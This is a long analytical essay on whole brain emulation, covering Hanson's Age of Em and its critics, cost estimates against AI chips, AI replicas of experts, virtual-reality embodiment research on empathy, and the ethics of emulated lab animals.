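Suppose a contract contains a dangerous clause, and each of three unrelated lawyers has a 90% chance of noticing it. If their oversights are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in 1,000. Three fresh copies of one lawyer will probably all notice it or all miss it, so the risk stays close to one in ten. The true gap is smaller, because real lawyers share some blind spots from studying the same books, and copies drift apart as their experiences differ. But spurs that split off from the same person this morning have hardly drifted, so these copies, which are the cheapest, give the least useful second opinions.

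A mistake is more serious when many copies share it. A lawyer who misunderstands a rule harms her own clients, but 10,000 copies of her could put the same bad clause into contracts across a country before any court looked at it. But anyone who found the error in one copy would know to look for it in all of them.

Hanson saw part of this in 1994, when he wrote that large families of copies might do badly in trades that reward creativity because they would think too much alike. He thought sameness could be an advantage in contract law, since a client who had worked with one copy would know what to expect from the rest. *The Age of Em* adds that good teams would combine members with different information and styles of thinking. A cautious client could therefore hire three lawyers, each from a different clan.

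An occupation might not have even three competing clans. Official US statistics list more than 800 occupations, so if each clan specialised in one, 1,000 clans would average little more than one per occupation. Clans could train for several jobs, and Hanson does not say that they would spread evenly. Still, a few hundred originals is a very small pool for producing rival schools of medicine, and a patient whose condition puzzled the leading clan might have nowhere else to go.

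Loyalty between copies is a further problem. If one copy of the lawyer drafted a contract, another copy is a poor choice to judge it. Hanson expects favouritism within clans to be harder to control than favouritism within families today. He also expects it to make professional experts less reliable, so that people rely on them less. Copying experts on a large scale might therefore reduce trust in expert advice.

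### Would the copies be docile?

Caplan's main objection is that Hanson has misjudged who would be copied. Whoever runs the first scans will choose the brains and the conditions in which the copies wake up. Caplan expects them to choose humble workaholics with little personal life and to own the copies as slaves, because most people would not regard software as human. He adds that the owners could use hunger, pain or the threat of deletion, and cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked effectively in fear of execution. Owners who picked docile people would not need to coerce the copies. In another post on Econlib, Caplan points out that slave owners used to pay "breakers" to make rebellious slaves obedient.

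Hanson has several replies:

- Slavery would bring in little money. If free copies already work for about what it costs to run them, an owner has almost nothing left to take.
- Threats of pain motivate people mainly in routine physical work, and the right comparison for emulated workers is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody gets results from by torture.
- The first scans would destroy the brain. As he argues in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, the first people scanned must therefore either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will.

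The first reply holds only if wages have already fallen. Until then, a clan with a rare skill would earn much more than its running costs, so stealing or owning a copy would be very profitable. Hanson has worried about this since 1994, when he imagined pirates making millions of illicit copies and torturing them into work. The bargain in the last reply protects only people who understand it and can enforce it. Karnofsky describes a rule that would make it worthless, under which whoever owns a server may run any person on it.

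Hanson and Caplan agree more about selection than they appear to. Hanson also thinks that low wages would select people who value life even when it is hard, and that lenders would look for candidates with "extreme and pliable values". They disagree about how far this selection would go. Caplan tested his view by checking the claims on five randomly chosen pages of Hanson's book, and judged 80% of them wrong. Hanson counted the same verdicts and found that Caplan had judged 63% of the claims wrong, half of them because Caplan thought the copies would be like robots.

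Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), thought employers would drug the copies and edit their minds until they could think of nothing but the task. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that wandering minds notice hidden problems and that rest breaks raise output. He added that Alexander, who had a demanding job and wrote long essays in his spare time, was the kind of worker employers in an emulation economy would want more of.

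Hanson is probably right that a mindless copy would be a bad consultant. A copy that is too eager to please is harder to rule out, because he expects successful emulated workers to flatter their bosses more than people do now and criticise them less. Patients have reason to fear such a copy, since a good doctor sometimes has to tell people things they don't want to hear.

### How much to trust the forecast

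Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap, markets are competitive and governments regulate lightly, then applies standard results from economics and other fields. Caplan replies on Econlib that everything depends on which people get copied, and that no standard theory covers this. A critic in Washington Monthly doubts that real markets find efficient arrangements as reliably as Hanson's method requires, since politics or imitation is often why companies resemble each other. Baum (2017), in *Book Review*, welcomes the use of social science and calls Hanson's book by far the most detailed account of such a world, but finds its case that the change would be good "unpersuasive".

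According to Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson writes in his book that the odds of a completely accurate forecast are less than one in a thousand. Hanson told Horgan that any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves a book.

Hanson's assumption that AI would progress slowly has aged badly. In *The Age of Em*, a talk with the same title as his book, he described asking researchers with 20 years in AI how far their field had moved towards human ability in that time. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way, which implies two to four centuries for the whole distance. Hanson therefore assumes in the book that AI will be less than halfway there when emulations arrive, leaving a long period in which human minds are the only ones worth hiring. AI models already do a good deal of programming and legal drafting. Yet Hanson had suggested in a footnote to the 1994 paper that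 computers might already be powerful enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer.

### The price of an hour

The example above assumed a running cost of $10 an hour. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, works out a figure from present hardware. Its central estimate is that one emulated person would need 20,000 AI chips, each renting for $2 an hour:

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

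The estimate is rough, and its author used an AI model extensively for such calculations. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, 200 times less than the copy's estimated $40,000. According to the memo, the copy might run up to five times faster than a brain. An hour of its thinking would then cost $8,000, still 40 times the human rate.

AI models are cheaper still. A 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments they produce), which cost between three and nine cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. If the same document takes a person three hours, the professional charges $600 and the emulation costs $120,000. An AI model that reasons at length before answering might use 100 times as many tokens, which would raise the cost to between $3 and $9.

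At these prices, Hanson's process would never begin. A law firm would hire the human lawyer, nobody would lend money for a copy, and wages would stay where they were. Karnofsky's 300 apprentices would cost $24 billion. The supply of chips also limits how many emulated people could run. The memo puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulated people if the chips were used for nothing else.

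The result is very sensitive to its assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one thing in the central case.

| Assumption | Cost of an hour of the copy's thinking |
|---|---|
| Central case: 20,000 chips at $2, human speed | $40,000 |
| The model has to keep its weakest synapses, so it needs 40,000 chips | $80,000 |
| Chips hold 288 gigabytes instead of 80, at the same rent | about $11,000 |
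| The copy runs at five times human speed on the same chips | $8,000 |
| Chip rents halve every four years until 2048 | about $880 |
| A compressed model needs 1,000 times less computing | $40 |
| Chip rents halve every two years until 2048 | about $20 |

Memory requirements determine the figures in the first three rows. The arithmetic would need only about 5,000 chips, and the rest hold the state of the synapses. The central case assumes that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has tested in a realistic brain model.

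The rows about falling rents matter most, because no one expects emulations to exist while rents are at today's level. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s. If rents halved every two years until then, a copy would cost about as much as in Hanson's example, and his argument would apply to human wages after all, but it would not if rents halved only every four years.

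Cheaper chips would not make emulations more competitive with AI, however, because AI models run on the same chips. The memo estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulated person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. That number would fall to about 200 if future models needed 100 chips each.

Compression might narrow the gap. This means training a smaller AI model to imitate the emulation, then running only the smaller model. One estimate cited in the memo is that the brain's useful work needs about 1,000 times less computing than a detailed simulation of its cells, but nobody knows how to achieve that saving. According to the memo, a compressed model could probably capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but it is much less certain that it could capture how her thinking develops over months. Producing the training data would also require running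 the full emulation first, and 10,000 hours at $40,000 an hour would cost $400 million. The compressed model would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it would no longer reproduce the brain's internal causes, and there would be no assurance that it had kept the parts of the expert's skill that never came up in training.

Speed is a harder limit for Hanson's scenario than price. The memo assumes that the model updates every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second and that all the chips wait for each other between updates. At 1,000 times human speed, each update would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, but a message takes about one microsecond to travel from one chip to another and back. Adding chips would not fix this, so Hanson's typical worker needs a kind of machine that does not yet exist.

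None of these prices includes the scan. If scanning one expert costs $10 billion, and 1,000 copies of her each work 5,000 hours a year for ten years, the scan alone adds $200 to every hour, as much as the human professional charges. More copies would spread the cost further, but only if enough clients wanted her in particular. Clients who need ordinary advice would have little reason to choose her, given what an AI model costs to use. The most likely customers are people who need one person's judgement and cannot get it any other way, such as a surgical team that wants to know what a dead colleague would have thought of a case none of them has seen.

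## Expertise without a brain scan: AI models and replicas built from an expert's words

AI already provides some of the access to expertise that brain emulation is meant to provide, at a tiny fraction of the projected price. A general AI model can do expert work for anyone who asks. A digital replica is an AI model built from a particular person's words or recorded behaviour and designed to answer as that person would. To justify its higher price, emulation has to offer something that neither of them can.

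### Doing expert work without the expert

In 2026 Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher a coded letter that one of Napoleon's generals had received in 1809. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), the model broke the code in six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. He gave it one blurry scan from a 1969 army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). The model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which different specialists would normally do.

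Church still wanted an expert's opinion. He spent some evenings going over the solution, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. Tomokiyo says that people using AI have cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September.

Ciphers suit AI unusually well. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, notes that AI is good at work that involves a lot of searching and testing. Even a beginner can usually tell when a model has solved a long cipher, because a wrong key nearly always produces gibberish, but someone who asks a model about chest pain has no such way to check the answer.

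In other cases AI mainly saves experts time rather than supplying knowledge they lack. Historians in Paris trained a system to transcribe 14,600 pages of Notre Dame's medieval archives, written in the abbreviated Latin of church notaries. Reading the pages themselves would have taken them several decades. The system gets between 88% and 94% of the characters right, which is too inaccurate for a final edition but good enough to help the historians find the pages that deserve a careful reading. Making many copies of one skilled manuscript reader would bring much the same benefit.

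### Whether people learn from it

Church got his letter deciphered without gaining much skill at code-breaking. For a school or a teaching hospital, that would be a failure. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published in November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues examined how AI affects learning. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, only 52 gave strong evidence about cause and effect.

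Students who had AI produce their work often learned less. Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. American students who used AI mainly to draft essays wrote better essays, but the advantage disappeared when they next wrote without help.

Another study used an online mathematics course as a natural experiment. Some practice problems were plain text, which students could paste into a chatbot, and others relied on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests.

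The results were better, though still mixed, when students asked AI to explain material or guide their practice. Some studies found gains that lasted three days to a week, while others found no advantage over ordinary materials. None of the evidence shows whether the gains last longer.

Advice for teachers has had mixed results too. In the March edition of the review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reported that AI guidance could be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. A later study found that a broader teaching chatbot lowered achievement among the students of weaker teachers. Walker and colleagues suggest that the results may differ partly because some tools' output takes more skill to judge and adapt. If so, less skilled people may be the least able to use an expert's advice well, even though they need it most.

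There are many more enthusiastic summaries, but they are hard to trust. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 had reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

The same distinction would apply to an emulated expert. An emulation of a great surgeon might teach trainees a lot by coaching them, but it would probably leave them no better at surgery if it made their decisions for them.

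### Where experts differ from the model

A general model's answers also tend to hide disagreement among experts. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put clinical decisions to 12 AI models, ten times each, and to 25 physicians. In a typical case, each of 11 models gave a consistent answer all ten times, while the physicians were about as divided as in an 18 to 7 vote. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians most. A patient could therefore ask one model repeatedly without learning that many doctors would advise something else.

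Judges can be influenced by facts that a model ignores. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o applied precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, but sympathy had influenced the judges.

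The judges may have been biased, or they may have learned over years on the bench to sense when a rule gives a bad result. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a faithful copy of a judge would reproduce the tendency either way. People who want a particular judge's or doctor's view, faults included, need a model of that person.

### Replicas of particular people

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) built an early replica of an expert by further training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting one answer from Dennett and four from the model for each. Participants then had to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

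Experts on Dennett's work scored 51% and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Ordinary participants did little better than chance. The experts chose a machine's answer about half the time, which is remarkable for such a weak model. But they saw only single answers and could not ask follow-up questions, which would be most likely to expose a shallow imitation. Some of the model's answers also misstated Dennett's views. And because Dennett had published on such questions for decades, the model could often reuse positions he had already taken.

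Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested replicas of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played games for real money. To make each replica, the researchers gave an AI model one person's material, except the answers it had to predict, and told it to imitate that person. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

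Replicas given both the interview and the survey answers matched people's responses to a standard social survey 72.8% of the time. People matched their own responses 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later, so the replicas did more than 90% as well as the people did. The 90% figure is flattering, because always choosing the most popular answer would match 59.3% of responses. The replicas closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

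These replicas did more than look up answers. The interviews directly answered only about one in ten survey questions and provided some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This weakens the diary argument somewhat, since a record can support correct answers to questions it doesn't cover. But most of the benefit came from a general picture of the person. For replicas built from interviews alone, deleting 80% of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

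The money games are more relevant to expertise because they test what people do, not how they describe themselves. The interviews and surveys didn't help the replicas predict people's choices in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replicas' average error was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. When people played the games a second time, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21.

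Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. The topics ranged from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. Each person's replica, or "digital twin", answered the same new questions.

Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Peng and colleagues measured how close each twin's answer came to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 83% on Peng and colleagues' measure.

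| What the model received about the person | Exact matches on a familiar survey (Park and colleagues) | Closeness on new questions (Peng and colleagues) | Correlation on new questions (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 35% | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | not tested | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| The fullest record | 72.8% | 74.8% | 0.20 |

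Adding a person's 500 answers to their age, sex, politics and similar details barely brought the twin's answers closer to the person's own. The correlation column is more useful because it shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. The twins also resembled one another too much, relied on stereotypes and behaved more rationally than their originals.

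Richer material can fix some of this. Park and colleagues found that a replica given only demographic details agreed more often with a generic model than with the person it imitated, but that adding the interview and survey answers reversed this. They found this for survey questions about attitudes, however, and their replicas still played the money games too rationally.

The low correlations also don't set a limit on what replicas can achieve. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which reanalysed twins from the same dataset, notes that a correlation depends partly on how predictable people are. A radiologist reading scans may be far more consistent than someone deciding whether to share a news story. The paper also notes that its results don't show that twins would cope with genuinely new topics.

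### Replicas of working experts

Surveys of the public provide little evidence about whether a replica can do an expert's job. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) tested a tool from his company K-Dense that searches for a named expert's public work and condenses it into a file for an AI agent to read. The tool's subjects include the AI researchers Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy. Kassis distinguished three things such a file might provide: access to what the expert has said, a recognisable voice, and the expert's judgement.

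Access was the clearest success. With the file, the agent answered all 20 questions about obscure passages in the experts' work, compared with at most 10 from memory. Kassis wrote the questions from the same material, which favoured the file. An ordinary keyword search of that material answered 15 to 17 of the questions.

On short, open questions, AI judges could usually tell which of four experts the agent was imitating. Adding several pages of evidence about the task lowered their accuracy by 23 percentage points, and on engineering tasks they did little better than guessing. A file that a model wrote from memory, without sources, was just as recognisable as the researched one, so sounding like an expert is poor evidence of thinking like one.

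The tests of judgement were too easy to show whether an expert's file helped. The agent found 94% to 97% of the faults planted in engineering tasks with or without the file, and did equally well on 16 new scenarios. Kassis concludes that the question remains open and suggests testing cases where the expert's known view differs from what the model would otherwise recommend.

He also describes a more ambitious replica, in which an agent would shadow a consenting expert for months, ask about decisions while the details were fresh, and let the expert correct its notes. Researchers would then compare the replica with the expert on later cases, including which clues each noticed and when each stopped looking. This method would recover some tacit knowledge, but only the part that shows up in the expert's behaviour or that the expert can explain when asked good questions.

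### What a brain scan would have to add

An AI model can also acquire a knack through practice, as a trainee does. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a model trained to reproduce the findings of scientific papers. Such tasks, like laboratory work, leave a lot unspecified. Faraday beat agents built on Claude and Codex on 73% of tasks from its training set and on 60% of tasks from research areas new to it. It seems to have learned a general approach to the work without copying any one scientist.

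So it isn't enough to show that an emulated surgeon knows things she never wrote down. A fair test would compare her emulation with the best alternatives:

1. While she is alive, researchers build a replica from her writings, recordings of her operations, careful interviews and her past decisions.
2. They train a second model on what happened to thousands of patients, with no attempt to imitate her.
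3. They collect new cases unlike those on record, favouring ones where she disagrees with her colleagues and with general AI models. She decides each case twice, some months apart, and the researchers keep her answers from everyone who builds the models.
4. After her death and the scan, the emulation decides the same cases.

Suppose an expert judges 200 cases twice and agrees with herself on 85% of them, while the replica agrees with her on 70% and the emulation on 80%. Chance alone would typically move the gap between the replica and the emulation by about four points, so the emulation's ten-point lead is reasonably good evidence that the scan captured something missing from the records. With only 50 cases, chance would typically move the gap by nearly nine points, and the same lead would be weak evidence.

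That would show the emulation is more like her, which matters to a team that wants her opinion in particular. Patients care more about whether the opinion is right. For them, the scan adds expertise only if the emulation makes good decisions in cases that both the replica and the model trained on outcomes get wrong, and does so often enough to outweigh its own mistakes. The emulation is most likely to do this where AI has little to learn from, such as rare conditions, new operations and decisions whose results take decades to appear. These are also the cases where it is hardest to establish which decision was right.

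Researchers could carry out the first three steps now with any willing expert. If the replica agreed with the surgeon's answers almost as often as she agrees with her own when asked again, a brain scan would add little.

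## Living in another body or mind: the claims about empathy and learning

Besides access to experts' opinions, some supporters of brain emulation hope it will let people feel what others feel or gain skills at will. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that emulated people could inhabit someone else's body or change their apparent race or gender. He also suggests they could make temporary copies of themselves, have each copy hear the same argument from a different speaker, and see whether the speaker's race or gender affected the copies' conclusions. The Carboncopies Foundation's essay *How Could Whole Brain Emulation Affect Us?* imagines people who can "obtain a multitude of skills". It also predicts that robots could become "fully empathetic" if engineers emulated the right functions of the human brain.

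These claims conflate talking to an emulated person, being emulated and given another body, and sharing another mind's experience. Only the second has much experimental evidence, which comes from virtual reality.

### Talking to an emulated person

Talking to an emulated person would be much like talking to anyone else on a video call. An emulated patient could describe chronic pain to students at every medical school at once, but the students would still learn about it only from her words and expressions. Emulation also wouldn't make a machine kinder than the person it copied. The Carboncopies essay concedes that empathetic robots would pose the same threat as human nature does.

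Still, listening to someone may do as much for empathy as borrowing their body. Canet and Marin-Garcia (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality*, pooled 85 experiments in which people used virtual reality headsets to learn about groups such as refugees or people with schizophrenia. In some, participants watched filmed scenes of a person's life and heard their story. In others, they took on the person's body in a computer-generated scene. Listening raised empathy and related responses by an average of 0.53 standard deviations and taking on the body by 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. (An effect of 0.5 would lift an average person above about 69% of the comparison group.)

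### Moving into another body

People can easily come to feel that another body is their own. In *If I Were You*, Petkova and Ehrsson (2008) used a headset to show participants the view from another person's position while matching what they saw to what they felt. Participants could feel they were in someone else's body even while shaking hands with their own.

In *First Person Experience of Body Transfer in Virtual Reality* (2010), Slater, Spanlang and colleagues put 24 men in a virtual room where a woman was stroking a seated girl's shoulder. Half of the men saw the room through the girl's eyes and saw her body when they looked down. The others watched from beside her. After about seven minutes the viewpoint rose to the ceiling, and the woman suddenly slapped the girl. The men who had seen through the girl's eyes felt more strongly that her body was theirs, and their heart rates slowed more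 at the slap, a sign of aversion. The viewpoint mattered more than whether the men felt each stroke as they saw it.

The Carboncopies essay reasonably cites this experiment as evidence that emulated people could feel at home in virtual bodies, but the men's reactions don't show that they understood girls any better afterwards.

Later studies looked for changes in attitude, often with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair faces with good and bad words. Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016), in *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, had women follow a virtual Tai Chi teacher while in a Black or White virtual body. The Black body reduced White participants' implicit bias for at least a week. Reductions produced in other ways have tended to wear off within days.

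The effect of virtual embodiment on racial bias seems to depend heavily on what happens in the scene. In *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias* (Banakou, Beacco and colleagues, 2020), White participants in a Black body showed more bias when the scene was unpleasant. *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* reports a reduction in a neutral scene and notes that both earlier studies with the opposite result had used negative or stressful ones. This complicates the empathy claim, because showing someone what discrimination is like presumably requires an unpleasant scene.

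The newest result is also discouraging. In *Virtual reality and implicit bias* (2026), 160 Italians took on the virtual body of either a Black asylum seeker from Burkina Faso or a White one from Ukraine. Having the Black body did not significantly change participants' racial bias, and having the White body increased it.

Across all their studies, Canet and Marin-Garcia found an average effect of 0.44 in the 66 older experiments and 0.36 in the 19 newer ones. The size depended on what the researchers measured:

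| What researchers measured | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Implicit attitudes | 0.53 |
| Intention to help | 0.47 |
| Emotional empathy (feeling concern for someone) | 0.45 |
| Explicit attitudes | 0.30, not statistically significant |
| Feeling close to the other person | 0.27 |
| Cognitive empathy (seeing things from someone's point of view) | 0.20, not statistically significant |
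| Actual behaviour, mostly donating money | 0.14 |

Participants' feelings and intentions grew stronger, but their behaviour changed only slightly. The effect was close to zero (0.09) toward people whom participants might blame for their own troubles, such as those with addictions. About half the studies used students aged 18 to 25, and the effect was not significant among the general public.

Cognitive empathy matters most for learning from an expert, because a trainee needs to see a case as the surgeon sees it. Earlier meta-analyses disagree about whether virtual reality improves it. Two found that virtual reality improved cognitive empathy but not emotional empathy. Canet and Marin-Garcia object that one of these included only three studies of cognitive empathy, and that the other treated a questionnaire for health workers as purely cognitive although it also measures compassion.

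Canet and Marin-Garcia used only measurements taken immediately after the experience, so their figures don't show how long the effects last. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that emotional empathy rises at first and then returns to its original level.

An emulated person could spend years in another body, with touch and movement. Canet and Marin-Garcia suspect that cognitive empathy needs longer and more convincing experiences than a headset provides, so emulation might do better. But Santa Clara University's *Can technology help us be more empathetic?* raises an objection that more time would not remove. It discusses a simulation that puts the viewer in the place of a Black man called Michael Sterling. If upbringing and identity shape how people experience the world, the viewer learns at best what it would be like if others began treating her as Michael,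 not what it is like for Michael, who has lived with such treatment since childhood.

The same limit applies to a young doctor whose emulation spends a month in the body of an 80-year-old patient. She would find out that the stairs hurt and that nurses talk as if she weren't there, which could well make her a better doctor. But because she would remember being young last month, she would not find out how it feels to have lost her strength over 20 years.

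### Sending copies to hear an argument

Karnofsky's proposal for exposing bias is an experiment on oneself, with identical copies in each group. It doesn't require anyone to understand another person's experience.

Detecting such a bias would still take many copies, because brains are noisy and copies who heard the same speaker might not all reach the same conclusion. Suppose 62% of the copies accept an argument from a man and 50% accept it from a woman. With 100 copies in each group, chance alone would typically move the gap by about seven points, so the 12-point gap would be only suggestive. With 1,000 in each group, chance would typically move it by about two points, and the bias would be clear. If the talk lasts an hour, the larger test would take 2,000 hours of running time, which would cost $20,000 at $10 an hour but $80 million at the memo's estimate for present hardware.

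If someone plans this experiment and then copies herself, every copy will remember planning it and be on guard against the bias she is looking for. Someone else would have to design the test and hide its purpose. Karnofsky expects that people might face pressure to take such tests, since others could ask them for evidence of how biased they are.

### What it is like to be someone else

An emulated person in a new body keeps her own mind. The philosopher Thomas Nagel explained why this matters in his 1974 paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Many bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down all day, but that tells her only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel argued that the bat's experience is tied to its own point of view, so the facts scientists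 can establish from outside leave it out.

One reply is that the barrier is technological. If engineers could grow the right circuits in a human brain and connect them to a sonar device, a person could perceive by echoes. With an emulation, they could make the change in software. But that person would learn what echoes are like for a human with sonar, not for a bat. To bring her closer to the bat, the engineers would have to remove her language and memories, and eventually nobody would be left who could compare the two lives or report back.

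Neither Karnofsky's post nor the Carboncopies essay extends the claims about empathy to animals, but virtual reality researchers have done so in a modest way. Canet and Marin-Garcia list a 2016 study by Ahn and colleagues which found that people felt more involved with nature after taking on animals' bodies in virtual reality. That change in feeling could be useful, but it isn't evidence that people learned what an animal feels.

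In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a related limit. Some experiences, such as seeing colour for the first time, teach people something they could not have learned any other way. Some also change what people want. Becoming a parent can do both, so a person can't fully judge beforehand whether she will like it, and afterwards she judges by different standards. Similarly, editing an emulation until it had a blind person's whole history might produce someone who knew what lifelong blindness is like but who might no longer care about the question that prompted the experiment.

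Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins conjoined at the head, are the nearest thing to a real case of shared experience. A bridge of tissue links their brains at the thalamus, a relay station for signals from the senses. *When Two Become One*, by Zohny and Savulescu, summarises reports that each twin can describe what the other's eyes see, locate a touch on the other's body and move some of the other's limbs, and that both react when one is hurt. The twins also say they talk to each other silently, though Zohny and Savulescu know of no experiment that has tested this.

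Experiments can show that information passes from one twin to the other, but they can't directly show whether the twins share a single experience or the same signal produces a separate experience in each of them. Krista objects to certain foods when Tatiana eats them, which suggests that sharing has limits even here. If Tatiana enjoys those foods, the twins share the taste but not the liking for it. Their brains also developed while connected, which would not be true of two adults who decided to link theirs.

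### Why nobody can copy a skill across

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) considers joining minds deliberately. Carboncopies' *May 2022 Newsletter* (2022) featured the idea for its implications for identity and empathy. An economist linked to a physicist might notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. One mind could also learn quickly by receiving copies of another's memories, or a light link could pass knowledge gradually from teacher to student.

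Linking living brains is difficult because of the number of connections needed. Between 200 and 250 million fibres join the two halves of a human brain, and Sotala and Valpola estimate that merging two minds would take at least millions of connections. The implant they cite for controlling a robotic hand had 96 electrodes. In a 2019 experiment that Zohny and Savulescu describe, two people watching a game like Tetris sent their decisions about whether to rotate a block to a third person, who couldn't see the screen. The third person received little more than a yes or a no, through magnetic stimulation of the brain.

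Emulation would remove this obstacle, since a connection between two emulated brains is only software. A harder problem is that each brain stores a skill in its own wiring. The effect of a synapse's strength depends on what the neurons on either side of it respond to, and that differs from person to person.

Suppose a surgeon's skill consists of two rules: ease off when the tissue is tense, and press when it bleeds. In her brain, neuron 1 responds to tension and neuron 2 to bleeding, so the skill is stored as a strong synapse from neuron 1 to "ease off" and another from neuron 2 to "press". In her student's brain, neuron 1 happens to respond to bleeding and neuron 2 to tension. If an engineer copies the surgeon's synapses into the student's brain, the student will ease off when the tissue bleeds and press when it is tense.

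The engineer could fix this with a table matching each of the student's neurons to one of the surgeon's. There are two possible tables for two neurons, but 3,628,800 for ten. In a real brain there may be no correct table, because many neurons together represent one thing and the student may have no neurons that distinguish what the surgeon has learned to feel. Their hands also differ in size. Nobody has a method for translating a skill from one brain to another.

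Sotala and Valpola answer that the brains could work out the translation themselves. They argue that most of the cortex processes information using variations of one general method, so it can learn to use almost any input. When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals to the region that normally handles sound, it developed responses to visual signals. Adults have learned to see crudely through a device that turns images into patterns of touch on the tongue.

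This makes a gradual link between teacher and student more plausible than an instant download. But much of the evidence comes from young animals, and Sotala and Valpola accept that the cortex becomes less adaptable with age. A student who needed months to make sense of the surgeon's signals would still be learning the skill slowly. Sotala and Valpola also expect that if someone cut the link, each mind would lose access to what the other knew, so the student would keep only what her own brain had stored while they were connected.

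### What a learner would get

Besides coaching from an emulated surgeon, emulation could offer a student a copy of herself that studies for longer than she can. Karnofsky suggests that emulated people could have copies of themselves study a question in depth and summarise the findings for them.

A copy's summary might be enough for a question about history or philosophy, but it conveys only the part of a skill that can be put into words, which is the limit emulation was supposed to remove. If a copy practises an operation for 2,000 hours and then talks to the original for an hour, it can pass on about 9,000 words. The practice changed the copy's synapses but not the original's. The copy does have one advantage over other teachers, which is that it remembers exactly what the original finds confusing.

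Merging the copy back into the original would be easier than merging two strangers, because both began with the same wiring, so no translation would be needed at first. Sotala and Valpola suggest combining the synaptic changes that separate streams of thought produce. For example, a synapse might have a strength of 1.0 when the two split, then rise to 1.3 during the copy's training and fall to 0.8 during the original's year. Adding both changes to the starting strength gives 1.1, which neither had reached by learning. Nobody knows whether a brain with many such values would keep the skills of either.

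All of this assumes that the original is already running as software. A living student could not send a copy to medical school and wait for its report, because a scan detailed enough to make the copy would destroy her brain.

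## Emulated laboratory animals: whether an emulation can suffer and how to treat it

Because a detailed scan destroys the brain, researchers will have to get emulation working on animals before they could defend trying it on a surgeon. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considered what they would owe those animals. Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, used to simulate neural networks for a living. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he switched off his office computer one evening and realised that he was deleting a network. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was squashing underfoot, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about.

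### Replacing live animals

Emulations could spare many laboratory animals. A scientist could save an emulated mouse's state, give the mouse a simulated drug, then restore the saved state and try a different dose. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of one of Sandberg's talks, calls a perfect emulated copy "the ideal lab animal".

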